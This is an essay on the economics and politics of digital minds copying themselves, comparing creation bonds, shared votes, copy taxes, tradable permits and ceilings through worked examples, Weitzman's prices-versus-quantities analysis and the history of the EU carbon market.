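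A creation bond like the one Shulman and Bostrom suggest answers the objection more directly, because the maker provides for the new copy in advance, so the copy needn't be poor. At 10% interest, a deposit of 150 credits yields the 15 credits a year that an idle copy costs to run, and a deposit of 200 yields 20. If the state paid every original 20 credits a year and required a 200-credit bond for each copy, every mind would have the same basic income, and the public would pay only for the originals.

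A bond of 200 costs the maker as much up front as a creation tax of 200, but the money goes to the copy instead of the treasury. A lineage that counts its members' income as its own loses nothing by paying the bond, so it would still make every copy that covered its running costs. That would make 210 copies, the same number as with the endowment, whereas the tax reduces the number to 150.

The bond could cost less for copies that never need it. Suppose a copy's maker borrows the 150-credit deposit at 12% and the deposit earns 10%. If the copy supports itself, the interest earned can go back to the maker, whose net cost is 3 credits a year. If the copy never works, that interest pays for its upkeep, and the maker pays the full 18 credits a year on the loan. The bond would be a small expense for Hanson's lawyer, whose copy has a job waiting, but someone who planned to make a thousand idle claimants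 would need 150,000 credits for the deposits.

The state should return the deposit to the maker only when the copy has savings of its own, and never because the copy has died. If makers got the deposit back when a copy ended, a maker would gain 150 credits by deleting an unemployed copy.

Insurers could put up the deposits for a fee, which would help makers with little capital. But the copies in a lineage tend to do the same work. If a new machine replaced A's members, an insurer that had guaranteed all 120 would face 120 claims at once. A deposit paid in full at the start is more expensive but avoids this risk.

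Poor minds would find it hardest to post a bond, and some may be poor through no fault of their own. Thoma thinks it is too harsh to make parents pay the whole cost of their children's equal prospects when an unjust society has already put the parents at a disadvantage, and that others should then bear part of it. Vallentyne answers that, "in principle, at least", people who start with worse prospects are entitled to compensation, which should take account of what children will cost them. In practice, a state that demanded the bond now and promised the compensation later would let rich lineages copy and stop poor ones.

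### Sharing one vote

A bond can't make up for the extra votes that new copies would add. If copies had to share their maker's vote, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, lineages A, B and C would have one vote each, and B and C could outvote A two to one however many copies A made.

A maker that had to share its vote with a copy would lose very little at first. A new copy wants what its maker wants, so two half-votes are as useful to them as one whole vote. They would lose something only once they disagreed, perhaps years later. Splitting the vote therefore removes the electoral reward for copying but does little to discourage it.

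Giving each lineage one vote abandons the idea that every person's vote should count equally. Counting the originals, lineage A has 121 members and lineage C has 31, so a member of C has almost four times as much say as a member of A. If the members of a lineage must vote as a block, a minority inside A has no say. Dividing the lineage's vote in proportion to its members' choices would be fairer. If A's members split 70 to 51, one side would get 0.58 of a vote and the other 0.42.

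A shared vote has the same problem as a shared grant. Suppose an original and its only copy disagree about an election, and every member of the lineage has an equal share of its vote. The copy can make eight copies of itself, and the nine of them will hold nine-tenths of the vote. If each mind must instead split its own share with the copies it makes, the nine still hold only half, and the original keeps the other half.

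Neither rule helps much against someone who mass-produces loyal minds from scratch, because such minds need not be copies of any voter. If each one counts as a new original with its own vote, a party could build as many as it can afford. Registering one lineage as several would have the same effect and would also bring in extra grants. If new minds must instead share their maker's vote, those made by a company would have no vote, because companies don't have one.

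Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, so that there is less to gain from making them. They argue that the law need not treat two beings identically in every respect, even if they have the same moral status. But this would penalize the copies for their maker's crime. With little or no vote, they would also have trouble defending their share of public money or a law that protected them from deletion.

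## The case for leaving copying unrestricted

Some writers would let digital minds copy themselves as often as they like. The economic case comes mainly from Hanson, who would rather politicians did nothing than tax copies. Other arguments come from older debates about human population. Some economists think that more people make everyone richer, and many people believe that parents alone should decide how many children to have.

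### How people could gain while wages fall

Hanson thinks almost everyone could get richer even while copies push wages down, because people can live on property as well as wages.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people each earn 50 credits a year in wages and another 50 from an equal share of the economy's capital, such as machines and buildings. Output is proportional to √(labour × capital), and workers and owners each get half of it. Copies then raise the number of workers to 400, while capital stays the same. Output doubles from 10,000 credits to 20,000. The workers' half is now 10,000 credits, but 400 workers share it, so each earns 25. The owners' half is also 10,000, and the original 100 people still own all the capital, so each receives 100. Any of them who keep working now get 125 credits a year in total, and any who stop still get 100, as much as they had before the copies arrived.

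Someone who owns nothing drops from 50 credits to 25. More generally, if copying multiplies output by s, the wage falls to 50/s and an average share of capital pays 50s. A person who owns a fraction k of the average share comes out ahead if

50/s + 50ks > 50 + 50k,

which simplifies to k > 1/s. If output doubles, people need at least half the average holding to avoid a loss. If it grows tenfold, a tenth is enough.

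Hanson attaches two conditions to his prediction. First, a large part of the copies' wages must go towards repaying loans for their hardware. He thinks competition between uploads would ensure this if the law lets lenders protect themselves, for instance by refusing credit to any upload whose copy has deliberately defaulted. Second, people must own a range of assets. Those who have only their ability to work could trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund, if financial institutions allowed it.

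That trade would have to happen early, because nobody will pay much for a lawyer's future wages once copies of a better lawyer are on sale. Hanson himself expects that some people will fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

Falling wages are no more a reason to tax copies than rising processor prices are. The National Academies call such effects, which work through markets, pecuniary externalities. Someone who accepts this could help the people who lose out without limiting copies.

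Hanson also argues that delay would make inequality worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held uploading back, so the first uploads would have a larger advantage over latecomers when it began. This is an argument against postponing uploading, but a much weaker one against a ceiling on each lineage, which would leave room for latecomers.

### More minds and more ideas

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a broader case for human population growth in Cato Unbound's *Population, Fertility, and Liberty* (2011). He thinks people who worry about overpopulation assume there is a fixed amount to share and forget that newcomers also produce. The most valuable things they produce are ideas, because billions of people can use an idea once one person has had it. A larger population also gives inventors more customers. If an idea is worth a dollar to each person and takes ten years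 to develop, nobody on an island of a hundred people will bother, but many will try in a world of seven billion.

Caplan adds that newcomers help pay for things that cost the same however many people there are, such as national defence. He first estimated the gain to American public finances at $217,000 per child, but corrected this to about $83,000 after finding that he had misread his source. He would tax pollution directly rather than limit the number of people.

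Copies would increase the number of customers as much as other newcomers would, but they might add fewer ideas. A thousand copies of one inventor would begin with the same knowledge and habits of thought, and Hanson concedes that this could be a handicap in creative trades.

Friedman argues that newcomers need not take other people's share of the world's resources, because a child isn't born owning an equal portion of them. To get what other people own, the child or its parents must offer something at least as valuable in return. He allows for exceptions, since the child might pollute, commit crimes or use politics to redistribute money to itself. A copy with a vote and a basic income would fall under the last exception from its first day.

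In a 1972 essay that Econlib (2011) quotes, Friedman also argues that parents respond sensibly to costs, because families shrank as children became more expensive to raise. If digital minds respond the same way, they will make very many copies of themselves, since copies are so cheap.

Caplan's strongest evidence is that population and prosperity have both soared over the past two centuries. Bostrom explains why this might not continue. Average income rose because economies grew faster than populations, and populations grew slowly because people wanted few children and needed years to raise them. Digital minds would not take years to raise, and they might want many copies of themselves. If an economy doubled every year while its population doubled every month, income per head would fall to about a two-thousandth of its original level in a year.

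### What a copier's choice shows

Hanson doesn't regard the copies' own poverty as a loss. He argues that a mind that keeps copying itself, knowing its copies will be poorer, shows that it prefers many poorer copies to one richer self. He compares such a mind to parents, who have children even though they could have more money and leisure without them.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to limit copying for the copiers' own sake. But the choice doesn't show that a copier wants everyone else to be free to copy too. Suppose ten rival lawyers each earn 100 credits a year. If only one of them makes a copy, the wage falls to 90 and that lineage earns 180. If all ten do, the wage falls to 45 and each lineage earns 90. Every lawyer earns more by copying, whatever the others do, but unless they value the copies for their own sake, all ten would prefer that nobody had. (Their clients would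 disagree, because they get twice as much legal work for less money.)

The minds that choose to copy are also unusual. Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay a loan. After enough copying, most minds will approve of copying because those who disapprove will have made few copies. Bostrom and Shulman therefore doubt that consent is enough protection. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all consent to their treatment.

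Hanson thinks lineages that copy themselves merely because they like being numerous would grow at first but eventually lose out to lineages that invest for the best long-term return. He therefore does not expect copies to become as poor as possible, though he does expect the winners to give up any "frills" that don't make them more productive.

### Large families and small ones

In *Em Redistribution*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that one lineage may have a higher average income per member than another, or it may have more members and more total resources. Governments often redistribute to reduce differences in individual income. But they almost never take from families with many descendants to give to families with few, so he expects little redistribution from large lineages to small ones.

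China is a large exception to this history. For years, while it was the world's most populous country, it charged parents for extra children. The National People's Congress' *Population and Family Planning Law of the People's Republic of China* (2001) has one chapter on rewards and another on legal liability. According to eChinacities, Article 41 required people who had children in breach of the rules to pay a "social maintenance fee". China Justice Observer's summary of the law lists rewards for couples who practise family planning and a certificate of honour for parents of single children. The fees went to the state, not directly to small families, and China has since abolished them.

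Elsewhere, governments more often give money to larger families. Caplan mentions French policies to raise the birth rate, which date from the 1930s, and Quebec's cash bonuses for babies. Hanson's "almost never" is therefore roughly right outside China.

Societies rarely take from large families, perhaps because human families seldom become large enough to alarm anyone. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper et al., 2023) compares inequality in the number of surviving offspring among individuals of the same sex, using records of 80,223 people from 90 societies and data on 49 other mammal species. In most mammals this inequality is greater among males than among females, but the gap is smaller in humans than in most other species. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to institutions that support monogamy, and especially to children's need for care from both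 parents. A copy needs no care from anyone, so nothing similar would keep lineages close in size.

The rarity of a practice doesn't show that it is wrong. For most of history, for example, almost no society let women vote. Hanson offers his observation as a forecast of what governments will do. Using it to defend free copying requires a further argument.

One such argument is that redistribution exists to help people who are badly off, and nobody is badly off just because another family is bigger. In the three-lineage example, a member of C earns the same whether A has 120 copies or 12. The argument is strong as long as size brings no power over other people, but if every copy votes, A's size matters a great deal to C.

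Redistribution by individual income could make the largest lineages richer. Hanson expects their members to earn little more than they need to live on. Suppose nine copies in one lineage earn 20 credits each, and a human who has made no copies earns 100. If a government made all ten incomes equal, each would be 28 credits. The lineage already had 180 credits in total, and it would gain another 72 from the human.

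Hanson doesn't think large lineages would end competition. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that most emulations will come from a few hundred lineages, and that probably none will exceed a third of the total. That might be enough competition for a labour market, but it is less reassuring in politics, where two lineages of that size could together win any election. Hanson also expects a few lineages to dominate each occupation, as a few brands dominate most kinds of product. The largest brand in the data he cites had 75% of its market.

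### A right to copy oneself

In 1967 some thirty countries agreed that only a family may decide its own size. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin quotes their statement in order to reject it. If digital minds have the same moral status as humans, they could claim the same freedom in copying themselves.

In *One child*, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2016) denies that humans have an unlimited right to have children. She argues that a right can be justified in two ways. The first is that people need something for a decent life, but the right to food doesn't include lobster and champagne, and one child is enough to make a family. The second is that people have a right to live by their own values, but this doesn't extend to acts that do devastating harm, which she thinks having a second child now does. She rules out forced abortion and sterilisation because people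 who have no right to do something still have rights over their own bodies, just as a farmer may not shoot a trespasser even if there is no other way to stop him. She does accept taxes and fines.

Conly's critics question how she gets to a limit of one. Magnusson (2016), in a review of *One child*, calls the number ad hoc because the harm a child does depends on how much that child will consume. He would consider limiting frivolous consumption before limiting something people value as deeply as having children. Sebo (2017), in *Review of "One Child"*, notes that a single birth may make no difference to the climate, so Conly needs a principle that lets the state restrict acts that do harm only in combination. Her example is ten heirs who each give their grandmother a ninth of a lethal dose of poison, so she would still have died if any one of them had not taken part. Sebo finds such a principle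 plausible but thinks the example is too unlike climate change to establish it.

The case for limits is in some ways stronger for copies than for children. A single lineage could empty a welfare fund by making 100,000 idle copies, so a state could justify stopping it without relying on a principle about combined harm. A mind that makes only one copy is more like the parents Conly discusses, which is a reason to exempt small lineages. The first copy may also satisfy most of the interests that a right to copy would protect, such as having company or someone to carry on one's work, and it is hard to see why a mind would need a thousandth. Bostrom and Shulman think reproductive freedom will need adapting for AIs, much as campaign finance laws restrict how billionaires exercise free speech.

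Magnusson's objection still holds against limits on copying that aim to save electricity, because a government could tax electricity directly. It doesn't hold against limits that aim to protect elections, because an idle copy that consumes almost nothing has the same vote as a busy one.

Other differences favour free copying. A copy, unlike a baby, doesn't depend on its maker's care, and the maker can judge fairly well whether it will be glad to exist, because the two have the same memories and tastes. The state could prevent copying without touching anyone's body, but it might have to inspect the computers on which digital minds think, which could be as invasive for them as a medical examination is for a human.

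A right to copy oneself would belong to the mind, not to a company that owns the hardware. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation partly because firms and states may lack a parent's sympathy for the minds they create. A defender of reproductive liberty can agree with them, since a mind copied against its will has also lost that liberty.

### Bostrom's three doubts about markets

Bostrom fears that efficient but joyless or unconscious minds will displace the conscious, playful ones he calls eudaemonic. Someone who trusts markets could reply that people who value eudaemonic minds can spend their own money on preserving them. Bostrom has three doubts about this reply.

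His first doubt is that powerful minds may seize property or capture governments. Eudaemonic minds might steal too, but they are less productive, so he expects them to lose more than they gain. Even with perfect courts, whoever first reached the resources of space would get them, because nobody owns them yet.

Bostrom also doubts that the values of eudaemonic minds will last. Some of these minds will lose those values as they learn or acquire new abilities, and their numbers will fall unless equally many minds change in the other direction. Copying helps because it transmits values exactly. Bostrom suggests that a mind could also authorise a copy to reverse any alteration that went wrong. Hardin describes a similar problem with voluntary limits on births. People who respond to an appeal to conscience have fewer children, so later generations contain more descendants of those who ignored it.

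The third doubt is that the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, so each person who values it can leave the cost to others.

Only part of this is an argument against free copying. The first remedy for insecure property is better courts, and economists usually recommend subsidizing a public good that is undersupplied, which is half of what Bostrom himself proposes. The doubt about values is harder to answer, because the faster lineages copy themselves, the less time anyone has to notice which values are disappearing.

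Bostrom and the defenders of free markets also disagree about what counts as losing. Eudaemonic minds might keep everything they own and still become a tiny fraction of the population. Bostrom would call that a disaster, because others would have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about property rights would answer that nobody had taken anything from the eudaemonic minds.

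A similar disagreement concerns humans. *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines most humans as idle and very poor, living on savings or state subsidies in a world whose best technologies they can't afford. The commentary calls this unlikely, because humans with some capital would do well if nobody stole it or tricked them out of it. The formula k > 1/s supports this for anyone who owns a reasonable share of the capital. People with no capital would depend on the subsidies.

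Those subsidies face Bostrom and Shulman's warning that a universal safety net needs limits on reproduction in the short run. This is a decisive objection to combining unrestricted copying with a payment for every mind. Giving up either one would answer it, and supporters of unrestricted copying would give up the payment.

### Where the case is strongest

Hardin wanted to restrict births, but he argued that the public would have no reason to do so if every family depended only on its own resources. In the world he described, the children of improvident parents would starve.

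For digital minds, a less brutal version might be possible. It would need three conditions:

- A new copy brings its lineage no extra votes or public money.
- Whoever makes a copy pays for its hardware and sets aside enough for its upkeep, perhaps through a bond.
- Courts protect everyone's property, including that of humans and small lineages.

Under these conditions, an extra copy could no longer shrink anyone's basic income or outvote anyone, and a clan of idle copies would have to live on its maker's money. Taxes on electricity could deal with pollution. Extra copies would get no extra share of the revenue, so the problem Bohn and Stuart found with sharing it per head wouldn't arise.

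Some harms would remain. People who own nothing would lose when wages fell, and secure property rights would do little to help them. A fault in one lineage could halt much of the economy, which would be a catastrophe even under Hanson's limit of a third. A rich lineage could pay for campaigns and lobbyists even without extra votes. The police would have to protect every copy, and the public cost would rise as copies multiplied unless makers paid for that as well. A maker could also fund a copy generously but treat it badly.

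The conditions may also undermine one another. Hanson opposes heavy taxes because well-integrated groups rarely fight, and that reasoning applies to votes and public money too. Copies that bring their lineage no extra share of either are not on the same terms as human children. With one vote per lineage, B and C could outvote A even though A's members were the majority. The property on which Hanson's argument depends would be safe only as long as A's members tolerated being outvoted.

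## Fixing the price or fixing the number

A tax of 20 credits produced the same result as an issue of 150 permits, with 100 copies for lineage A, 40 for B and 10 for C. The results matched because the authorities knew in advance what copies were worth. They could therefore set the price that produces the number they want, or set the number and let trading lead to the same price.

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) starts from the equivalence between fixing a price and fixing a number. Weitzman remarks that Western economists tend to prefer prices while most other people prefer direct limits, but finds no general reason for either preference. Naming the right price takes exactly the same information as naming the right number. He also points out that companies almost never use prices to share out resources among their own divisions. The choice matters only when the authorities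 are mistaken, because their error then changes the number of copies under a tax and the price under permits.

### When copies are worth more than expected

Suppose every copy is worth 20 credits a year more than the authorities expected, perhaps because clients want more digital lawyers. The nth copy is then worth 140 − n credits a year to A, 80 − n to B and 50 − n to C.

If the tax stays at 20, A stops at 120 copies, B at 60 and C at 30. The total is 210 instead of 150. There would also have been 210 copies with no tax and no surprise. With 150 permits, the total stays at 150 and the price rises. At a price of p, the lineages want 270 − 3p permits, which equals 150 when p is 40, double the price the authorities expected. With a ceiling of 50 copies each, A and B can't grow, but C goes from 30 to 50, so the total rises from 130 to 150.

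If every copy is instead worth 20 credits less than expected, the tax reduces the population to 100. Under the permit system, the lineages would want exactly 150 permits if permits were free, so the permit price falls to zero.

| | As expected | Copies worth 20 more | Copies worth 20 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 20 | 150 copies | 210 copies | 100 copies |
| 150 permits | 150 copies, price 20 | 150 copies, price 40 | 150 copies, price 0 |
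| Ceiling of 50 each | 130 copies | 150 copies | 100 copies |

How bad these outcomes are depends on the harm the copies do. If each copy does 20 credits of harm however many there are, the right number of copies after the good news is 210, and the tax produces that number without anyone revising it. The permits prevent 60 copies that would have been worth 1,770 credits and done 1,200 credits of harm, so the population misses a net gain of 570 credits.

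Suppose instead that the data centres can power only 150 copies, and that each further copy does 100 credits of harm by causing power cuts. The permits prevent any copies above that limit, but the tax allows 60 of them, which are worth 1,770 credits and do 6,000 credits of harm.

### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman worked out how large the difference is on average. He writes about producing something useful, such as clean air. For copying, the useful product is restraint, and each copy that a lineage does without is one unit of it. The marginal cost of restraint is what the next copy given up would have been worth to its lineage, and the marginal benefit is the harm that copy would have done. The result depends on how steep these two curves are:

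- v is the slope of marginal cost, which is how much the value of one more copy falls each time the population grows by one.
- h is the slope of marginal benefit, which is how much the harm from one more copy rises each time the population grows by one.

In the three-lineage example, the value of the next copy falls by one credit for every three copies added, so v is 1/3.

Suppose the authorities aim for the number of copies at which they expect one more to be worth as much as the harm it does. Every copy then turns out to be worth e credits more than they expected. Permits keep the number at that target. Under a tax, the lineages keep copying until the value of the next copy has fallen by e, which takes e/v extra copies.

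The first extra copy is worth e credits more than the tax, and the last is worth no more than the tax. The average is e/2, so together they bring in (e/v) × (e/2), or e²/(2v), on top of the tax. The harm also grows. The first extra copy does only as much harm as the tax covers, but the last does h × e/v more than that. Half of this, times the number of copies, gives he²/(2v²) of harm that the tax doesn't cover. The advantage of the tax is the difference between the two amounts:

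e²/(2v) − he²/(2v²) = e²(v − h)/(2v²).

The answer is the same if copies are worth less than expected, because squaring e removes its sign. To allow for every error the authorities might make, replace e² with its average, σ²:

advantage of a price over a number = σ²(v − h)/(2v²).

A tax is therefore better than permits if v is larger than h, and worse if v is smaller. (Weitzman writes C″ for v and −B″ for h.) With an error of 20 and harm that doesn't rise, the formula gives the tax an advantage of 600 credits, while counting whole copies gives 570.

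Larger errors increase the loss from choosing the wrong instrument, but they don't change which one is right. A small v is more worrying. If the value of a copy fell by only one credit for every 30 copies, the same error of 20 would lead to 600 extra copies under the tax instead of 60. If harm also rose by one credit for every three copies, the tax would do 54,000 credits worse than permits. The value of digital minds could easily fall this slowly, since a business that can use one competent worker can often use thousands at nearly the same wage.

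Mistakes about the harm don't appear in the formula, because they hurt both instruments equally. Weitzman makes an exception when these mistakes are correlated with mistakes about the value of copies. Suppose an election is near and each copy has a vote, which makes each copy 20 credits more valuable but also 20 credits more harmful to everyone else. The right number is then still 150, but the tax admits 60 more copies just before the election, which are worth 1,770 credits and do 2,400 credits of harm.

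### Thresholds, known and unknown

Weitzman's examples of steep curves include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. He also imagines an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be safer than offering a price and hoping to get enough, though it would be inefficient because some airlines could supply them more cheaply than others.

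A voting majority is a threshold of this kind. Suppose 200 humans vote alongside the copies in the example. With 150 permits, the humans keep their majority. With a tax of 20, they lose it if copies are worth 20 credits more than anyone expected. (The permits protect the humans here, but do nothing for B and C, since A still holds 100 of the 150.)

The argument is much weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose overloading a power grid would do 3,000 credits of damage, and engineers think the grid is equally likely to fail at any number of copies from 100 to 300. Each extra copy in that range then adds a 1 in 200 chance of failure, an expected cost of 15 credits. That cost is the same for the 101st copy as for the 299th, so the expected harm rises steadily and a tax can cover it. Some thresholds are known exactly, such as the number of votes that make a majority, but officials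 may have little idea how many copies would cause a public backlash.

A fixed number can also allow too many copies. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe later work in which Weitzman prefers taxes to tradable quotas for fisheries when managers don't know how many young fish a stock will produce. A tax can leave a chosen number of fish uncaught, which a quota can't guarantee. The equivalent for digital minds is a limit meant to leave enough hardware for others. If a shortage raised the running cost of each copy by 20 credits, the population would fall to 100 under the tax. It would stay at 150 under the permits, because the permit price would fall to zero, offsetting the higher running cost.

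### Errors that differ between lineages

The authorities may overestimate the value of one lineage's copies and underestimate another's. If A's copies are worth 20 credits more than expected and B's 20 less, then under the tax A makes 120 copies, B 20 and C 10. The total is still 150, and tradable permits produce the same result at the original price of 20 credits. A ceiling of 50 copies per lineage would stop A from making more, even though its copies were worth more than expected. Weitzman shows that a price performs better relative to separate orders as the number of producers with independent errors grows, because it shifts production to whoever can do it most cheaply. But a fall in the price of processors would probably affect every lineage at once, so the resulting errors wouldn't cancel out.

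According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed quantities can work better than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, and trading is never the most efficient choice if the benefits of regulating each good are independent. The risk that one fault stops all of A's members is separate from any harm C causes, so a tax or a ceiling on A would deal with it better than permits that A can buy from C.

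Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives a different argument for a ceiling. In his model, the regulator knows how much people want a good and how much harm it does on average, but not whose use does the most harm. The regulator can set any schedule of prices and chooses the one with the best worst-case result. For a harmful good, that turns out to be a simple ceiling on each person's use. A tax on copying would do worst if the lineages keenest to copy also did the most harm per copy, since they would pay the tax and keep copying.

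Kang also finds that a uniform tax can be best if the regulator knows whether harm rises or falls with eagerness. For copying, the regulator would have to know that the most eager lineages do less harm per copy than the others. Planning for the worst case also gives up a lot of benefit when the worst case doesn't happen, as the flat-harm example showed.

### Permits with a safety valve

A government can combine the two instruments. Economists have studied such hybrids since at least the 1970s, and Kang cites a 1976 paper by Roberts and Spence as an early contribution.

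Suppose the authorities issue 150 permits and promise to sell as many more as anyone wants at 30 credits each. If copies are worth what the authorities expected, the price is 20 credits and nobody buys the extra permits. If each copy is worth 20 credits more than expected, the price rises to 30 and stops there. The lineages want 180 permits at that price (270 − 90), so the population ends at 180.

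| How fast the harm rises | Tax of 20 (210 copies) | Extra permits at 30 (180 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | gains 600 | gains 450 |
| One credit for every three copies | no difference | gains 300 |
| One credit for every copy | loses 1,200 | no difference |

The table uses Weitzman's approximation to compare each scheme with holding the number at 150. The mixed scheme does reasonably well in every row, which makes it attractive to a government that doesn't know how fast the harm rises. In the middle row, 180 happens to be the best possible number.

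The authorities can also promise to buy permits back at a minimum price. If copies are worth 20 credits less than expected and the minimum is 10 credits, the lineages use only 120 permits and sell the other 30 back for 300 credits.

Selling unlimited permits at 30 credits no longer guarantees a limit on their number. If copies were worth 30 credits more than expected, the lineages would want 210 permits at that price and could outvote the 200 humans. The authorities could prevent this by selling at most 40 extra permits, which would keep the total from passing 190. If copies were then worth 30 credits more than expected, the permit price would rise to about 37 credits.

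### When copying outpaces the law

Weitzman notes that if planners could adjust their policies continually and producers responded at once, it wouldn't matter whether planners fixed the price or the number. Digital minds might respond at once, but governments would take longer to change a tax or quota. Jason Ying, a strategist at the bank BNP Paribas, told S&P Global that changing the EU's carbon market through the legal process could take 12 to 18 months.

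If a population doubles every d months and a new tax rate takes T months, the population grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime. Assume, for illustration, that it doubles every month. In the three-lineage example, the lineages would grow from 150 copies to 210 in about 15 days and then stop, because further copies would not be worth the tax. They would keep the extra 60 copies for the rest of the year. If nothing stopped them, 150 copies would become about 614,000 in a year. To keep the overshoot below 10%, the authorities would have to revise the rate within about a seventh of the doubling time, or roughly four days.

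Permits avoid this overshoot because the number of copies can't rise unless more permits are issued. The permit price may go much too high, but it can come down the next day, while extra copies with moral status can't be undone so easily. Baldursson et al. (2004) found that allowing for irreversible decisions can change the comparison between taxes and quotas. For copying, irreversibility seems to favour a fixed number.

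The tax could adjust automatically to the number of copies. For example, the rate could be 20 credits at 150 copies and rise by one credit for every three copies after that. If copies are worth 20 credits more than expected, the lineages should settle at 180 copies and a rate of 30 credits, without a new law.

This works only if the rate keeps up with the count. Suppose officials count the copies once a month and the lineages adjust fully in between. The first count finds 150 copies, so the rate stays at 20 and the population grows to 210. The next count raises the rate to 40, and at that rate the lineages want only 150 copies. Once they have shut down 60, the rate returns to 20 and the cycle starts again. The population swings between 150 and 210 and never settles at 180. If the law forbids shutting copies down, the population stays at 210. A gentler rule, raising the rate by one credit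 for every six additional copies, would settle at 190 after smaller swings, but only if the lineages could delete or pause members.

### Carbon prices since 2006

The EU's carbon market shows how far a permit price can move. During its first phase, the price fell from €30 a tonne on 24 April 2006 to €11.50 on 2 May, after several member states reported emissions well below expectations (IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006)). Ifri's *Which lessons have we learned* reports that it was below 20 cents by early 2007. In the three-lineage example, the price of 150 permits likewise falls to zero when copies are worth less than expected.

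The surplus of permits exceeded 2.1 billion in 2013, and the EU agreed on a remedy, the Market Stability Reserve, in 2015 (*Understanding Carbon Trade Dynamics* (2025)). The reserve began operating in 2019, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. It responds to the number of unused permits in circulation, not to the price. According to CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve (MSR)* (2026), if more than 1,096 million permits are in circulation, the reserve withholds 24% of the total in circulation from auctions over 12 months, and if there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds the excess over 833 million.

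Prices recovered but remained volatile. They passed €100 in February 2023 (Young, 2023, *EU ETS reaches record highs*). ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) gives yearly averages of €83 for 2023, €65 for 2024 and €74 for 2025. Prices also fell sharply within years, by 26% in two months in early 2025 and by 29% between January and March 2026, from €90 to €64. Prices in the smaller British market fell by about a third in under three weeks in early 2026, according to figures in OPIS's *EU Carbon Market Slumps to Seven-month Low on EU ETS Policy Uncertainty*.

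It is hard to tell how much the reserve helped, because energy prices and the wider economy also affect the carbon price. *Tail Dependence in EU Carbon Markets* (2026) cites a review which found that the reserve supported prices when demand fell during the COVID-19 pandemic but may make them more volatile after unexpected shocks.

One possible reason is delay. ESMA puts permits in circulation for 2025 at 1,023 million, 190 million above the threshold. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026) reports that the reserve will withhold those 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027. A population of digital minds that doubled every month from the end of 2025 would double eight times before this correction began and twenty times by its end.

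Politics also moves the price. RiEnergia (2026) attributes the fall in early 2026 partly to growing opposition to the scheme across Europe. At the time, the law cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million. The European Commission proposed in April to stop cancelling them, and in October the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to raise the threshold to 700 million (EUROMETAL, *The EU has reached a provisional agreement on changes to the ETS*, 2026). Because the legislature can change the number of permits, traders had to guess how many there would be as well as how many permits companies would need.

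The EU plans to launch a second carbon market, for buildings and road transport, in 2028, with a limited safety valve like the 40 extra permits above. If the price passes €45 a tonne, in 2020 prices, the reserve can release 40 million extra permits, double the amount in the original rules (The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026)). Ministers also replaced a rule that released permits suddenly at a fixed level of scarcity with a more gradual one, which should avoid some of the swings that abrupt rules cause.

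Price swings would matter more to digital minds than to power stations. Suppose permits last a year and only A's copies become 20 credits more valuable. The permit price rises from 20 to about 27 credits, and C can afford three copies instead of ten, so seven of C's members lose their permits even though their work is worth as much as before. Letting each instance keep its permit for as long as it exists would prevent this.

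## Who bears the burden under each instrument

Hanson would use a copy tax to compensate people who lose from copying. He concedes in a footnote that this is "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich" if one counts each copy separately. He expects copies to earn little, while many of the people whose wages they undercut will still own property. Counting by lineages of copies can change the result, because much of the money then comes from the most successful lineages.

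### Counting copies and counting lineages

Suppose the flat tax of 20 credits applies in the three-lineage example, and the government gives the revenue to 30 humans who have never made a copy. Before the payment, each human has an income of 100 credits a year, which is invented like everything else in the example. The members of each lineage share their earnings equally, and the table counts only the copies that the lineages choose to run under the tax.

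| | Members | Income per member before and after tax | Income of the whole lineage before and after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 69.5, then 49.5 | 6,950, then 4,950 |
| B | 40 | 39.5, then 19.5 | 1,580, then 780 |
| C | 10 | 24.5, then 4.5 | 245, then 45 |
| Each human | 1 | 100, then 200 | 100, then 200 |

Every individual copy is poorer than every human, and the tax the copies pay doubles the humans' incomes. If we count lineages instead, each human is a lineage of one with 100 credits, and even lineage C starts with more than twice that. Lineage A, by far the richest, pays two-thirds of the tax.

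Counting lineages makes the tax look better than it is, though. Compared with no tax, A loses 31% of its income, B loses 56% and C loses 90%, including the value of the copies they give up. The richest lineage pays the most credits, but C, the poorest, loses the largest share of its income.

Comparing individuals also has a problem, because the copies' incomes are counted after running costs, while the humans still have to pay for food and rent. If a human needs 80 credits a year to live, each human has 20 to spare, less than the average member of any lineage has before the tax. In that case the tax takes from the better off, but the payment of 100 credits leaves the humans much richer than the copies who funded it. Hanson's forecast is less favourable to the tax, because he expects copies to have little left after running costs.

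Equalising individual incomes would instead move money from humans to large lineages of poorly paid copies. In *Em Redistribution*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that this transfers wealth from the descendants of less successful humans to those of more successful ones. Someone who compares individuals will tend to approve of that transfer and object to the copy tax, while someone who compares lineages will tend to do the reverse. Lineage totals can also hide inequality within a lineage. Hanson reports that financial inequality between American families is only a third as large as inequality between siblings.

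The other instruments divide the burden differently. The next table shows each lineage's yearly gain or loss compared with no restriction, excluding the benefit of preventing harm.

| | A | B | C | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax of 20 | −2,190 | −990 | −390 | 3,000 |
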